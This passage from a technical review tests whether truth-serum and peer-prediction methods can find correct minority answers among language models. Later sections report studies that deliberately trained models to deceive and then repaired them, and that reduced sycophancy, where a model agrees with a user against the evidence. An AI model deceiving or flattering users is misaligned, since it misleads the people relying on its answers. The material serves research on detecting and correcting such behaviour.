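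Liu also tried *split conformal prediction*, which uses items with known answers to set a threshold and then returns every answer that passes it. The returned set is meant to include the right answer with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. The SP rule missed the target frequencies by an average of 2.1 percentage points, the smallest error among the methods, compared with 3.9 for the full truth serum score. Liu recommends using these scores to estimate uncertainty rather than to replace a vote, which is reasonable but abandons the goal of correcting the majority.

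Liu blames the loss of accuracy on models' shared training data, on their lack of strategic motives, and on confidence ratings that do not behave like consistent beliefs. The lack of strategic motives is the least convincing explanation, because the SP rule depends on honest answers, and having models with no reason to lie should, if anything, help it work.

### Current models and a natural test

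Neither study shows how the strongest current models would do. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested five open models from 2025, and Liu's abstract does not name the four models used. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) included OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in a large panel, but asked them only for their own probabilities, not for what the other models would say. Both companies have since released stronger models.

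Douven's panel shows that models' answers can contain useful information about future events, even though polling found none in Predict-the-Future. Fifteen models estimated the probability of events from Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money. Douven trained two methods of combining the estimates on 160 questions with known outcomes, then tested them on 94 questions that the market settled after all the models' training data ended. Both methods were more accurate than any individual model or simple averaging. One method, a logistic regression that essentially gives each model a weight, did about as well as a neural network.

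These methods had the correct answers to the earlier questions, so they do not refute Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, who make an exception for systems that learn from externally checked answers. The models also remained substantially less accurate than the prediction market, even when Douven used the market's estimate from the date each model's training data ended.

Douven separated the later questions because some models might have seen the outcomes of the earlier ones in training. On the full set, the large commercial models appeared to be 35.8% better than the small models that run on a personal computer. On the 94 later questions, the difference fell to 8.9%, so much of the large models' apparent skill probably came from already knowing the outcomes.

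That contamination could be useful for testing the SP rule. Three of the panel's fifteen models, all versions of Claude, had training data that ran to July or August 2025, while the other twelve had cutoffs in January 2025 or earlier. The outcome of a question that the market settled in the spring of 2025 might therefore appear in the training data of those three alone. If the prompt listed the other models and their training cutoffs, the three would also have a basis for predicting that the rest would answer wrongly. An experimenter could then ask all fifteen for a vote and a prediction, and check whether the SP rule selects the answer given by those three.

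## What a panel of models must contain for a correct minority to be found

For the surprisingly popular rule to correct a panel of language models, at least one model must give the right answer. The right answer must get more votes than it would if it were wrong. The panel must also, on average, predict more votes for the wrong answer than that answer gets. Crowds of people must meet much the same conditions, but models can fail to meet them in ways that people don't.

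Suppose that four panels of models say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and predict what percentage of the panel will say yes. The numbers are invented:

| Panel | Actual "yes" vote | Prediction by yes-voters | Prediction by no-voters | Average prediction | SP answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 100% | 90% | – | 90% | Yes (wrong) |
| Exact forecasts | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | No verdict |
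| Overestimates the error | 80% | 95% | 80% | 92% | No (right) |
| Each side expects agreement | 80% | 80% | 30% | 70% | Yes (wrong) |

No predictions could have corrected the unanimous panel, because the rule rejects an answer only when its vote falls below the predicted vote, and no prediction can exceed 100%. The other three panels cast identical votes, so any rule that only counts votes must give them the same result. The surprisingly popular rule gives no verdict for the panel that predicts its own vote exactly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models are good at predicting one another, and this skill makes the rule less effective.

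The mistaken models are the majority, so their predictions largely determine the average. Suppose 80% of a panel wrongly votes "yes". If those models predict a 90% "yes" vote, the rule chooses "no" as long as the dissenters predict more than 40%. If they predict only 75%, the dissenters would have to predict more than 100%, which is impossible. The rule can therefore find the correct minority only if the mistaken models predict wide agreement with their answer.

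### How often nobody dissents

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solve the same problems separately, and counted how often all four gave the same wrong answer. The last column below is that rate divided by the rate at which the panel's most common answer was wrong.

| Questions | Most common answer wrong | All four gave the same wrong answer | Share of the panel's errors without dissent |
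|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 2.7% | 1.4% | 52% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 4.4% | 0.4% | 9% |
| OlympiadBench, harder mathematics | 26.6% | 4.0% | 15% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 63.1% | 3.0% | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | 54.2% | 14.3% | 26% |

On most of these sets, at least one model usually disagreed when the panel was wrong, though the dissenter may have been wrong too. Unanimous errors were most common on MMLU-Pro. Shared misconceptions or mistakes in the answer key are more likely causes than the ten-option format, which Liu blames. Wrong answers do coincide more often in that format than on open questions, but four mistaken models choosing at random from nine wrong options would all choose the same one only about 0.1% of the time.

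The 3.0% on GPQA comes from six of 198 questions, each of which Liu examined. On two, the models were right, but the grading software rejected their wording. On a third, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kilojoules per mole, while the answer key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which Liu describes as the same quantity in other units. On another, the models made the same assumption when counting a particle's revolutions in an accelerator. On the fifth, they linked a radio absorption line to the substance it usually indicates, and on the last, they left out the same details of a molecule's shape. Liu concludes that the models share conventions and rules of thumb. That explanation fits these cases better than a shared false belief, such as the one about Philadelphia.

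The GPQA rate could be too high or too low because of how the answers were graded. Liu reports that the software compared the letters of the chosen options, but the six cases are written answers. If the software compared wording instead, models that gave the same wrong answer in different words would have counted as disagreeing. The panel's accuracy, 37% on GPQA and 46% on MMLU-Pro, is also surprisingly low for models of this strength.

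Liu gives a formula for the rate of unanimous errors in a panel of M models:

unanimous errors = s^M × average over questions of (1 − p)^M.

Here p is a model's chance of being right on a particular question, and s is the chance that a mistaken model gives the most tempting wrong answer. On a yes/no question, s is 1 because there is only one wrong answer. The formula assumes that p varies between questions according to a beta distribution, and the correlation between models' errors sets how widely it varies. Liu measured an average correlation of 0.47 for models from different families and 0.68 for repeated samples of one model. For voters who are right on 70% of yes/no questions, the formula gives these rates:

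| Voters | Unanimously wrong, 4 voters | Unanimously wrong, 15 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.8% | practically 0% |
| Different families (correlation 0.47) | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| One model, sampled repeatedly (correlation 0.68) | 18.3% | 11.7% |

These figures are only a rough guide, because they apply a correlation measured on mathematics and science to yes/no questions. But they suggest that a larger panel contains more dissenters, and that adding new models helps more than taking more samples from a model already on the panel.

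Recent models often repeat the same mistake when the answer options are reordered. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), twelve models answered each question eight times, with the options in different orders. Each model gave the same wrong answer all eight times on between 12.1% and 27.0% of the questions. For GPT-6.1-sol, this works out to about 17%. A panel made up of repeated answers from one of these models would have no dissenting answer on those questions.

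### Correct by luck

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions to answer without looking anything up. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. The majority was therefore wrong on 48 questions, and at least one model chose the right option on 43 of those.

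Manrique and colleagues take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But the questions had four options, and 15 models choosing at random would include at least one correct answer

1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7%

of the time. The real models knew much more than that, since even the weakest was right on 57.7% of the questions. Still, when only one or two models get a question right, they may simply have been lucky.

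The wrong votes were more concentrated. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. Questions that only one or two models missed may inflate this figure, because a model that errs alone counts as complete agreement. Manrique and colleagues conclude that no rule can recover the right answers without supervision, but their evidence is that a majority vote failed. The models' accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so the weighted votes that Ai and colleagues tested might have recovered some of the right answers.

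Every model missed the same five questions, some of which they had little chance of answering correctly. One depended on a document that the prompt did not include, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine. The correct answers to the other two were "both" and "none". Adding similar models would probably not have helped with the question that depended on the missing document, because none of them would have had any evidence about what it said.

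Lucky votes don't help the SP rule because they don't depend on the truth. Suppose 60% of a panel always says Philadelphia is the capital, and the other 40% toss a coin. The panel then votes 80% yes whether or not the statement is true. An accurate prediction would be 80% in either case, leaving no gap between the predicted and actual votes. If the predictions were 92% for some other reason, the rule would choose "no", but it would also choose "no" if Philadelphia were the capital.

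Adding models that often disagree with the others does not fix a panel. *The One-Word Census* (2026) ranks 105 models by how unusual their answers are. Microsoft's phi-4 came first, avoiding the most common answer 73% of the time. The prompts seem to have let models choose any word they wanted, so an unusual answer there is not a sign of special knowledge.

A dissenting answer among repeated samples of one model is best seen as another draw from the model's usual mix of answers to that question, not as the view of a better-informed respondent. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares runs of 32 samples in which the most common answer was wrong with simulations in which every sample was drawn independently from that mix. For five open-weight models, the simulations reproduced practically all the agreement in the real runs.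 The mix may still depend on the truth, if "no" comes up more often for false statements than for true ones, but extra samples only measure the mix more precisely.

### The pull of famous answers

Philadelphia is tempting because it is famous. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, tested whether fame has the same effect on models. They kept each question and its right answer fixed and changed only the wrong options, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each option was. In one question, for example, the right answer was Marie de' Medici, and a model chose the better-known Marguerite of Valois. The table shows accuracy on 874 questions that require combining several facts:

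| Model | Random wrong options | Three wrong options, all more famous than the right one | One very famous wrong option, two moderately famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | – |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | – |
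| o1-mini | 70.1% | 64.5% | – |

Three famous wrong options lowered the stronger models' accuracy by about six or seven points but did not lower the small models' accuracy. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that names can be so famous and so irrelevant that a model rules them out easily. One very famous option among less famous ones lowered the small models' accuracy by three to six points. This setup is closer to the Philadelphia question, in which a single name stands out.

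The paper's more dramatic figures depend heavily on the test design. One model chose "popular but wrong" answers far more often than right ones, but all three wrong options in that test were famous, so every mistake counted as a popular one. In another test, five small models first answered questions without seeing any options. When they were then shown the right answer alongside more famous wrong ones, they chose correctly on only 52% of the questions they had first got right. Abdallah and colleagues attribute this to the fame of the wrong options. But they give no figure for the same questions with random wrong options, and Llama-3-8B did no worse overall with famous wrong options than with random ones, so the multiple-choice format may explain much of the drop.

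A strong model that loses six or seven points still keeps most of its right answers, so its votes still depend largely on the truth. This is encouraging for the SP rule, which can tolerate a strong pull toward a famous answer as long as votes also change with the correct answer. The pull was much stronger when the right answer was "none of the above". Models chose that option only 11% of the time and the most famous name 34% of the time, which is consistent with the Colombian panel's trouble with "both" and "none".

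### Predictions that have to be too high

In the original Philadelphia example, people overestimated the "yes" vote because they were unsure of the truth. A model may not be uncertain about how other models answer. If its training data include results showing that 65% of models answer "yes", it can predict 65%.

The theory suggests getting around this by asking each model for two forecasts, one assuming that Philadelphia is the capital and one assuming that it is not. In the example, the correct forecasts are 90% and 65%, and their average of 77.5% is well above the actual 65%. The models could be sure of the answer, but they would have to imagine how others would vote if that answer were wrong.

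*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports some evidence that models misjudge each other in the required direction. In groups of agents playing assigned roles, 80% privately opposed a policy. After a group discussion, the experimenters asked each agent who opposed it what percentage of the group privately agreed with them. The average estimate was 66.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 49.4% for GPT-4o. The figures for Kimi-K2.7 contradict each other, because the average estimate is given as 41.7% but only 0.1% of estimates as below 50%.

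Opposition was thus more common than the agents predicted, as an informed minority's answer should be. But the agents had just watched a discussion in which others hid their objections. Models that answer a factual question separately aren't misled in this way, so the result is only weak evidence of what they would predict.

### Asking what people would say

The models could vote as usual but predict how people, rather than other models, would answer, because they were trained on a great deal of text about what people believe. If 80% of the models answered "yes" but the panel predicted that 92% of people would, the rule would choose "no". It would choose the answer that models give more often than they predict people would, which is sensible if models are more accurate than people but prone to the same mistakes.

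Predicting people's mistakes and avoiding them are separate skills. In *Belief-Sim* (2026), models were given information about beliefs and predicted whether particular people would accept a claim. They also judged whether the claim was true. Several open models predicted people's judgments more accurately than they judged the truth. Grok-4-Fast was good at telling true claims from false ones but worse at predicting what people would think of them. The most knowledgeable model may therefore not be the best one to use for predictions.

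The evidence that people and models err in the same subject areas is weak. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with those of people on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On questions settled before the launch of ChatGPT, the models' and people's average errors across five subject areas had a correlation of 0.87. On later questions, the correlation was −0.28. With only five subject areas, neither figure is strong evidence. The method fails if the panel has a misconception of its own. For example, if 80% of models wrongly answer yes but predict that only 60% of people will, the rule selects the wrong answer.

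A panel could also keep human voters and have a model predict how people will answer, which would spare respondents the harder of the two questions. Three searches in October 2026 found no published test of the SP rule that used models' forecasts of human answers, whether the votes came from people or models.

The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) also reports that the simulated answers of all nine models it tested left out some response categories that real people use in the European Social Survey. This would matter a good deal here, because if a forecast gives an answer no votes, a single vote makes it more common than predicted, even if the answer is a bad one.

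### Fame and weaker models as forecasters

One could also estimate the expected vote directly from fame. Abdallah and colleagues do something close to this with a correction called PopDebias. It treats a model's probability for an option as the product of the option's popularity and the model's real belief, so dividing by popularity leaves the belief. Suppose that fame alone would give Philadelphia 85% and Harrisburg 15%, and that a model asked for Pennsylvania's capital gives them 60% and 40%. The ratios are 0.71 and 2.67, so the corrected answer is Harrisburg. If the question were which city is bigger and the model gave Philadelphia 95%, the ratios would be 1.12 and 0.33, and the corrected answer would be Philadelphia.

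This resembles the prediction-normalized vote that Prelec and colleagues used for questions with several answers, but it uses fame in place of people's predictions. Abdallah and colleagues report that it improved all 22 open models they tried it on, with the largest gain, 54.1 percentage points, under strong pressure from famous wrong options. Large gains are easy to get when every wrong option is more famous than the right one, because always choosing the least famous option would then score 100%. The method needs a small set of questions with known answers to set its parameters.

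Weaker models might answer as a person would who knew little beyond how famous each option is. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) asked models to compare pairs of things on a numerical quantity and, separately, to state the number for each. The smallest models' choices followed surface cues, such as popularity, more closely than they followed the models' own numbers. For larger models, the reverse was true. Small models' votes could therefore stand in for predictions, and the rule would choose the answer that gains support as models improve.

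But a weak model may know too little to be tempted. Suppose that half the small models would say Philadelphia 90% of the time and the other half guess. Together they vote

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%

yes. If 80% of the stronger models say yes, the wrong answer is again surprisingly popular. The results with three famous wrong options point the same way, since those options drew only the stronger models away from right answers.

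Earlier versions of the same model would not be a dependable substitute either. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested models at different stages of training, using common misconceptions and true claims that sound false, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. The models switched back and forth between giving the true answer and the one that sounds true, so an earlier version may be less prone to a misconception than a later one.

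### Models with different training data

A panel is most likely to contain an informed minority when some models have learned something that others have not. Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee this. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when their designs and developers differ. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed more closely with Gemini 3.1 Pro than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That comparison is weaker evidence about their mistakes, because two accurate models agree mostly because both are right.

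*Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing a panel by how differently the models reason instead of by their names. It measures these differences from the models' written reasoning on other tasks, then uses the selected models to predict future events. A panel chosen this way may contain more dissent, but models that reason differently from the same facts can still share a false belief. The selection also doesn't give the models information about which mistakes the others will make.

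Differences in the models' training data are more promising. One Colombian question depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, C-517, which Manrique and colleagues list as later than the models' training data. Only one of the 15 models answered correctly, and with four options that could easily have been a guess. A model trained on the ruling would have had a basis for its answer. Douven's panel would allow a better test because three of its models had later training data than the rest.

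## 2026: truth serums and peer prediction as training rewards

Liu suggested that truth serums do little for a panel of language models partly because the models have no strategic motives. During training, however, a scoring rule can change a model's behavior, because reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. In 2026, three groups of researchers used truth serums or peer prediction as training signals. One group repaired a model that had learned to deceive, another tried to stop models from flattering users, and the third worked on mathematical reasoning. None of their methods needs correct answers for training.

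### Answers as clues to other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, score an answer by how much it helps a separate model predict what others will answer. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. The separate model is called the expert, although it can be far weaker than the participants. It estimates how likely participant t was to give the answer it gave, once after seeing participant s's answer and once without it. Participant s then receives

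score = ln P(t's answer | s's answer) − ln P(t's answer).

The method sums these scores over all participants that s could help predict, and over all experts if there are several.

The Philadelphia crowd can serve as a small case. Suppose the expert knows the common prior and how the votes would split in each world. Before seeing any answers, it expects a given respondent to say no with probability 17.5%. After seeing somebody else's "no", it raises this to 25%. A "no" therefore earns ln(0.25/0.175) = +0.36 when the other respondent also said no, and ln(0.75/0.825) = −0.10 when the other said yes. In the actual crowd, 35% say no, so the average is

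0.35 × 0.36 − 0.65 × 0.10 = +0.06.

The average for a "yes" is −0.02. The minority answer wins because a "no" leads to a forecast of 75% yes, which is closer to the real 65%. No-voters earn the better prediction score under the Bayesian truth serum for the same reason. Here, though, the respondents don't state meta-predictions, so the expert supplies them. Qiu and colleagues, like Prelec, rely on better-informed respondents being able to guess where others will go wrong.

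The expert reads three earlier questions with the answers that "Alice" and "Bob" gave to each. It then reads the new question and Alice's answer, and the program calculates the probability that the expert would write Bob's answer word for word. Answers are typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the reasoning affects the score much more than the conclusion does.

The first theorem assumes that participants and experts share a prior over everybody's answers and that the experts report their probabilities honestly. Honest answering is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher average reward. A second theorem allows priors to differ, as long as they come from the same population and the differences are bounded. It guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, and only with many participants and experts. Qiu and colleagues note that their theorems cover a lone deceiver but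 not collusion.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. To repair it, they collected answers from four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which they had told to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about one sixtieth the size. They then trained the damaged model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and they used the answer key only to measure accuracy.

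The training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than having SmolLM-135M or even a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly. But the same training had little effect on a Llama model that had not first learned to deceive. This suggests that the reward restored answers the model could already give and taught it little new.

In separate tests, the researchers scored honest and deceptive versions of the same model without training it further. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the grader. Peer prediction worked even when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert, and it generally worked better as the size gap grew. The table shows how often the honest version of Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than the deceptive one. Random guessing would give 50%.

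| Expert | Honest version scored higher |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80.3% |
| SmolLM-360M | 78.5% |

Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who cannot work out the answer alone relies more on witnesses, so honest testimony helps more and lies do more damage. The explanation is plausible, but the 3-billion-parameter expert did worse than guessing, so size is not the only factor. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best.

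### Sixty-four responses from one model

A model can also mislead without being told to deceive. *Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with a user against the evidence. For example, if a user asks whether to tilt the head back during a nosebleed and adds that he always does, a model that would otherwise have said no may say yes. Mytsyk and colleagues used the BTS score as a reward to train models to be less sycophantic, with a single model in place of a crowd.

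For each question, the model writes 64 responses, and each counts as a respondent. Its vote is "true" or "false", and its meta-prediction is a percentage. Its private signal is the answer its own reasoning supports, which varies because the model samples its words at random. A common prior can only be assumed for human respondents, but the 64 responses share one almost automatically because they come from the same model and the same prompt. No response can see the other 63, so each is uncertain about the vote shares, much as a person would be.

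The program calculates each response's BTS score with α = 1, so the scores add up to zero. The update then favors responses with positive scores over those with negative scores.

The theorems make the truth serum's usual assumptions, with each signal drawn independently from the model's belief about the question. They also assume that every answer has a nonzero probability, and that each response either reports its signal or copies the user, with a chance of copying that does not depend on the signal. Under these assumptions, in a very large group, copying the user receives a lower reward than honesty when averaged over questions, whatever fraction of the group copies. Copying may still receive a higher reward on a particular question. Mytsyk and colleagues also note that a difference in expected reward does not prove that training will reduce sycophancy.

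They tested the method on 1,000 true/false questions about geography, science, health, common myths and other subjects, each with a user's opinion attached. They trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 questions and tested it on 100 others. Before training, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 23% of the questions. Afterwards it did so on 4%, and accuracy in the presence of the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. They also trained the same model with other rewards:

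| Reward | Change in how often the opinion altered the answer | Change in accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Full BTS score | −19.0 points | +13 points |
| Information score only | +24.5 points | −29 points |
| Prediction score only | −13.6 points | +11 points |
| Correct answers | −18.0 points | +17 points |
| Peer truth serum | −15.0 points | +14 points |
| Robust BTS | +11.3 points | −13 points |

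The full score did about as well as rewarding correct answers. With the information score alone, nothing kept the predictions realistic, and the model collapsed into giving a single answer. The success of the prediction score alone is harder to explain, because that score does not depend on the vote. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the prompt itself may have had an effect, since it stated that answers more common than expected would earn a reward. They also suggest that responses on the majority side may tend to contain better predictions.

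Robust BTS, the version by Witkowski and Parkes that guarantees honesty in small groups, made sycophancy worse, while the peer truth serum reduced it despite having a weaker guarantee. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that rewarding rarer answers more highly matters more than the equilibrium guarantee. They add that robust BTS scores a response against only two others, so its rewards are noisier than those of BTS, which uses all 64, and this could also explain the failure.

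The results for other models were weaker. On the true/false questions, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B worsened by one to three points, which could be chance. Phi-3-mini improved by nine points, but the researchers had used correct answers to choose which stage of its training to test. In longer conversations, where a user keeps pushing back, all five models held their position for more turns than before, and the increase was significant for three of them. Each result comes from a single training run. Ordinary training on examples with correct answers brought SmolLM3-3B's rate down to 1% with about one eightieth of the compute, so the BTS reward makes sense mainly where correct answers are scarce.

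### Learning from the last of several solutions

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, had three small models solve a mathematical problem one after another. Each model reads the earlier solutions before writing its own, and the last solution serves as the reference. For each earlier response, the method calculates

r = ln P(last solution | problem, response) − ln P(last solution | problem),

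using the probabilities of the model that wrote the response. This has the same form as Qiu and colleagues' score, but here it determines how strongly the model trains on its own response:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(r/3)).

A response that makes the last solution 20 times as likely has r = 3 and a weight of 0.27, while one that makes it one-twentieth as likely has a weight of 0.73. The last model trains on its own solution at full strength. The order of the models changes after each pass through the problems.

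Feng and colleagues reason that a model that already agrees with the group needs little correction. But the formula trains each model to repeat its own response. A larger weight therefore makes a response that disagrees with the reference more likely, when the stated aim is to bring the model into line. The intuition doesn't explain the gains, although accuracy did rise. The table gives the average for Gemma-2-2B, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B:

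| Problems | Before training | Training on own answers | Training on majority answers | Peer-predictive self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous equations | 15.6% | 15.3% | 15.6% | 18.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 26.0% | 26.6% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 64.5% | 64.7% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The models trained on the same problems they were later tested on, but without the answers. Results for a single model typically varied by one to three points between runs, so some individual gains, such as Gemma's 0.9 points on the word problems, could be chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because the method beat both simpler kinds of self-training for all three models on all three sets. The gains mostly leveled off within five passes.

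Feng and colleagues argue that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a model that reads several attempts can often produce a better answer than any of them. This works for mathematics, where a reader can check each step. It does not help much with a question like "What is the capital of Pennsylvania?", because a model needs the same knowledge to reject "Philadelphia" as to answer correctly.

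### When every model has the same false belief

If all the models in a group sincerely believe that Philadelphia is the capital, the last solution in Feng and colleagues' method will repeat the error. The last model trains on that solution at full strength, and the others train on their own versions of the error, because the weights are always positive. Feng and colleagues warn that self-training can reinforce errors in this way, but they leave this possibility out of their theory by assuming that the quality of the reference can only rise. Under their equations, every model eventually reaches perfect accuracy if the reference or at least one model has some ability at the start.

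In Qiu and colleagues' theorems, an honest answer is the participant's own answer, whether or not it is true. If everybody in the Philadelphia crowd said "yes", the ideal expert would give each "yes" a score of +0.02 and anyone who switched to "no" a score of −0.10, so the reward would favor honestly reporting a false belief.

If some participants know better, the result depends on what the expert knows. The table compares the ideal expert with one that knows nothing about Pennsylvania but has noticed that two participants agree 70% of the time. The crowd again answers 65% yes and 35% no.

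| | Expert that knows the common prior | Expert that knows only the agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" with no other answer shown | 82.5% | 50% |
| Probability of "yes" after seeing a "yes" | 84.1% | 70% |
| Probability of "yes" after seeing a "no" | 75% | 30% |
| Average score for answering "yes" | −0.02 | +0.04 |
| Average score for answering "no" | +0.06 | −0.21 |

Scoring with the second expert rewards the misconception, for the same reason that pooled agreement rates led the SP rule to wrong answers in Ai and colleagues' tests. The experts in the experiments were probably more like the second. Three unrelated examples show how similar two participants' answers are, but not which questions mislead them, and a model with 135 million parameters contains little information about that.

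To check whether their method merely rewards similarity to the majority, Qiu and colleagues repeated the tests with three honest and three deceptive models from different families, and small experts still did better. The results were mixed with four copies of one model. When Mistral-7B was the expert and at least half the copies were deceptive, the deceptive answers scored higher. With the much smaller SmolLM-360M, honest answers kept their advantage against two deceivers, but the results against three were inconsistent. A sincere misconception may be harder to overcome than a deceptive majority, because the models that share it all give the same false answer, whereas models told to deceive can each invent their own.

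How well the method identified correct answers also varied widely by subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, which would include questions about capitals. One possible reason is that models make different errors in calculations but tend to share errors about facts.

If all 64 responses in a group give the same wrong answer and predict with complete confidence that the others will too, each gets a BTS reward of zero and the update changes nothing. If the predictions are less confident, the responses differ only in their prediction scores, so training raises the predictions without changing the answer.

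When the responses are divided, the BTS reward could in principle correct a misconception. The model predicts what percentage of people on Earth will say "true", but the program compares this prediction with the model's own 64 responses. Suppose 60% of the responses wrongly recommend tilting the head back, and each comes with a prediction that 80% of people would agree. The wrong answer has an information score of ln(0.60/0.80) = −0.29 and the right one ln(0.40/0.20) = +0.69, so training favors the minority answer. But the prediction score also rewards predictions that match the model's own responses, so the gap between the two should shrink during training. If the prediction had been 50% from the start, the wrong answer would have scored +0.18 and the right one −0.22.

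The accuracy figures show no such corrections. On test questions without a user's opinion, SmolLM3-3B's accuracy fell by two points after training with the ordinary prompt and did not change with the prompt that also asked for a prediction. The gain of 13 points appeared only under pressure from the user, so the model had mostly learned to keep answers it would have given without that pressure. The reduction in flattery is therefore not evidence that the reward can recover a correct answer that only a minority of responses give. Mytsyk and colleagues accept this limit, writing that "on a model whose beliefs were wrong the same reward would preserve the error".

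Every question in their training set came with a user's opinion, so the reward could act by reducing sycophancy on all of them. A test of whether the reward recovers correct minority answers would leave out the opinions and use questions that the model usually gets wrong but sometimes gets right. If training raised accuracy on those questions without lowering it on questions where most responses had been right, the reward would have done more than make the model honest.
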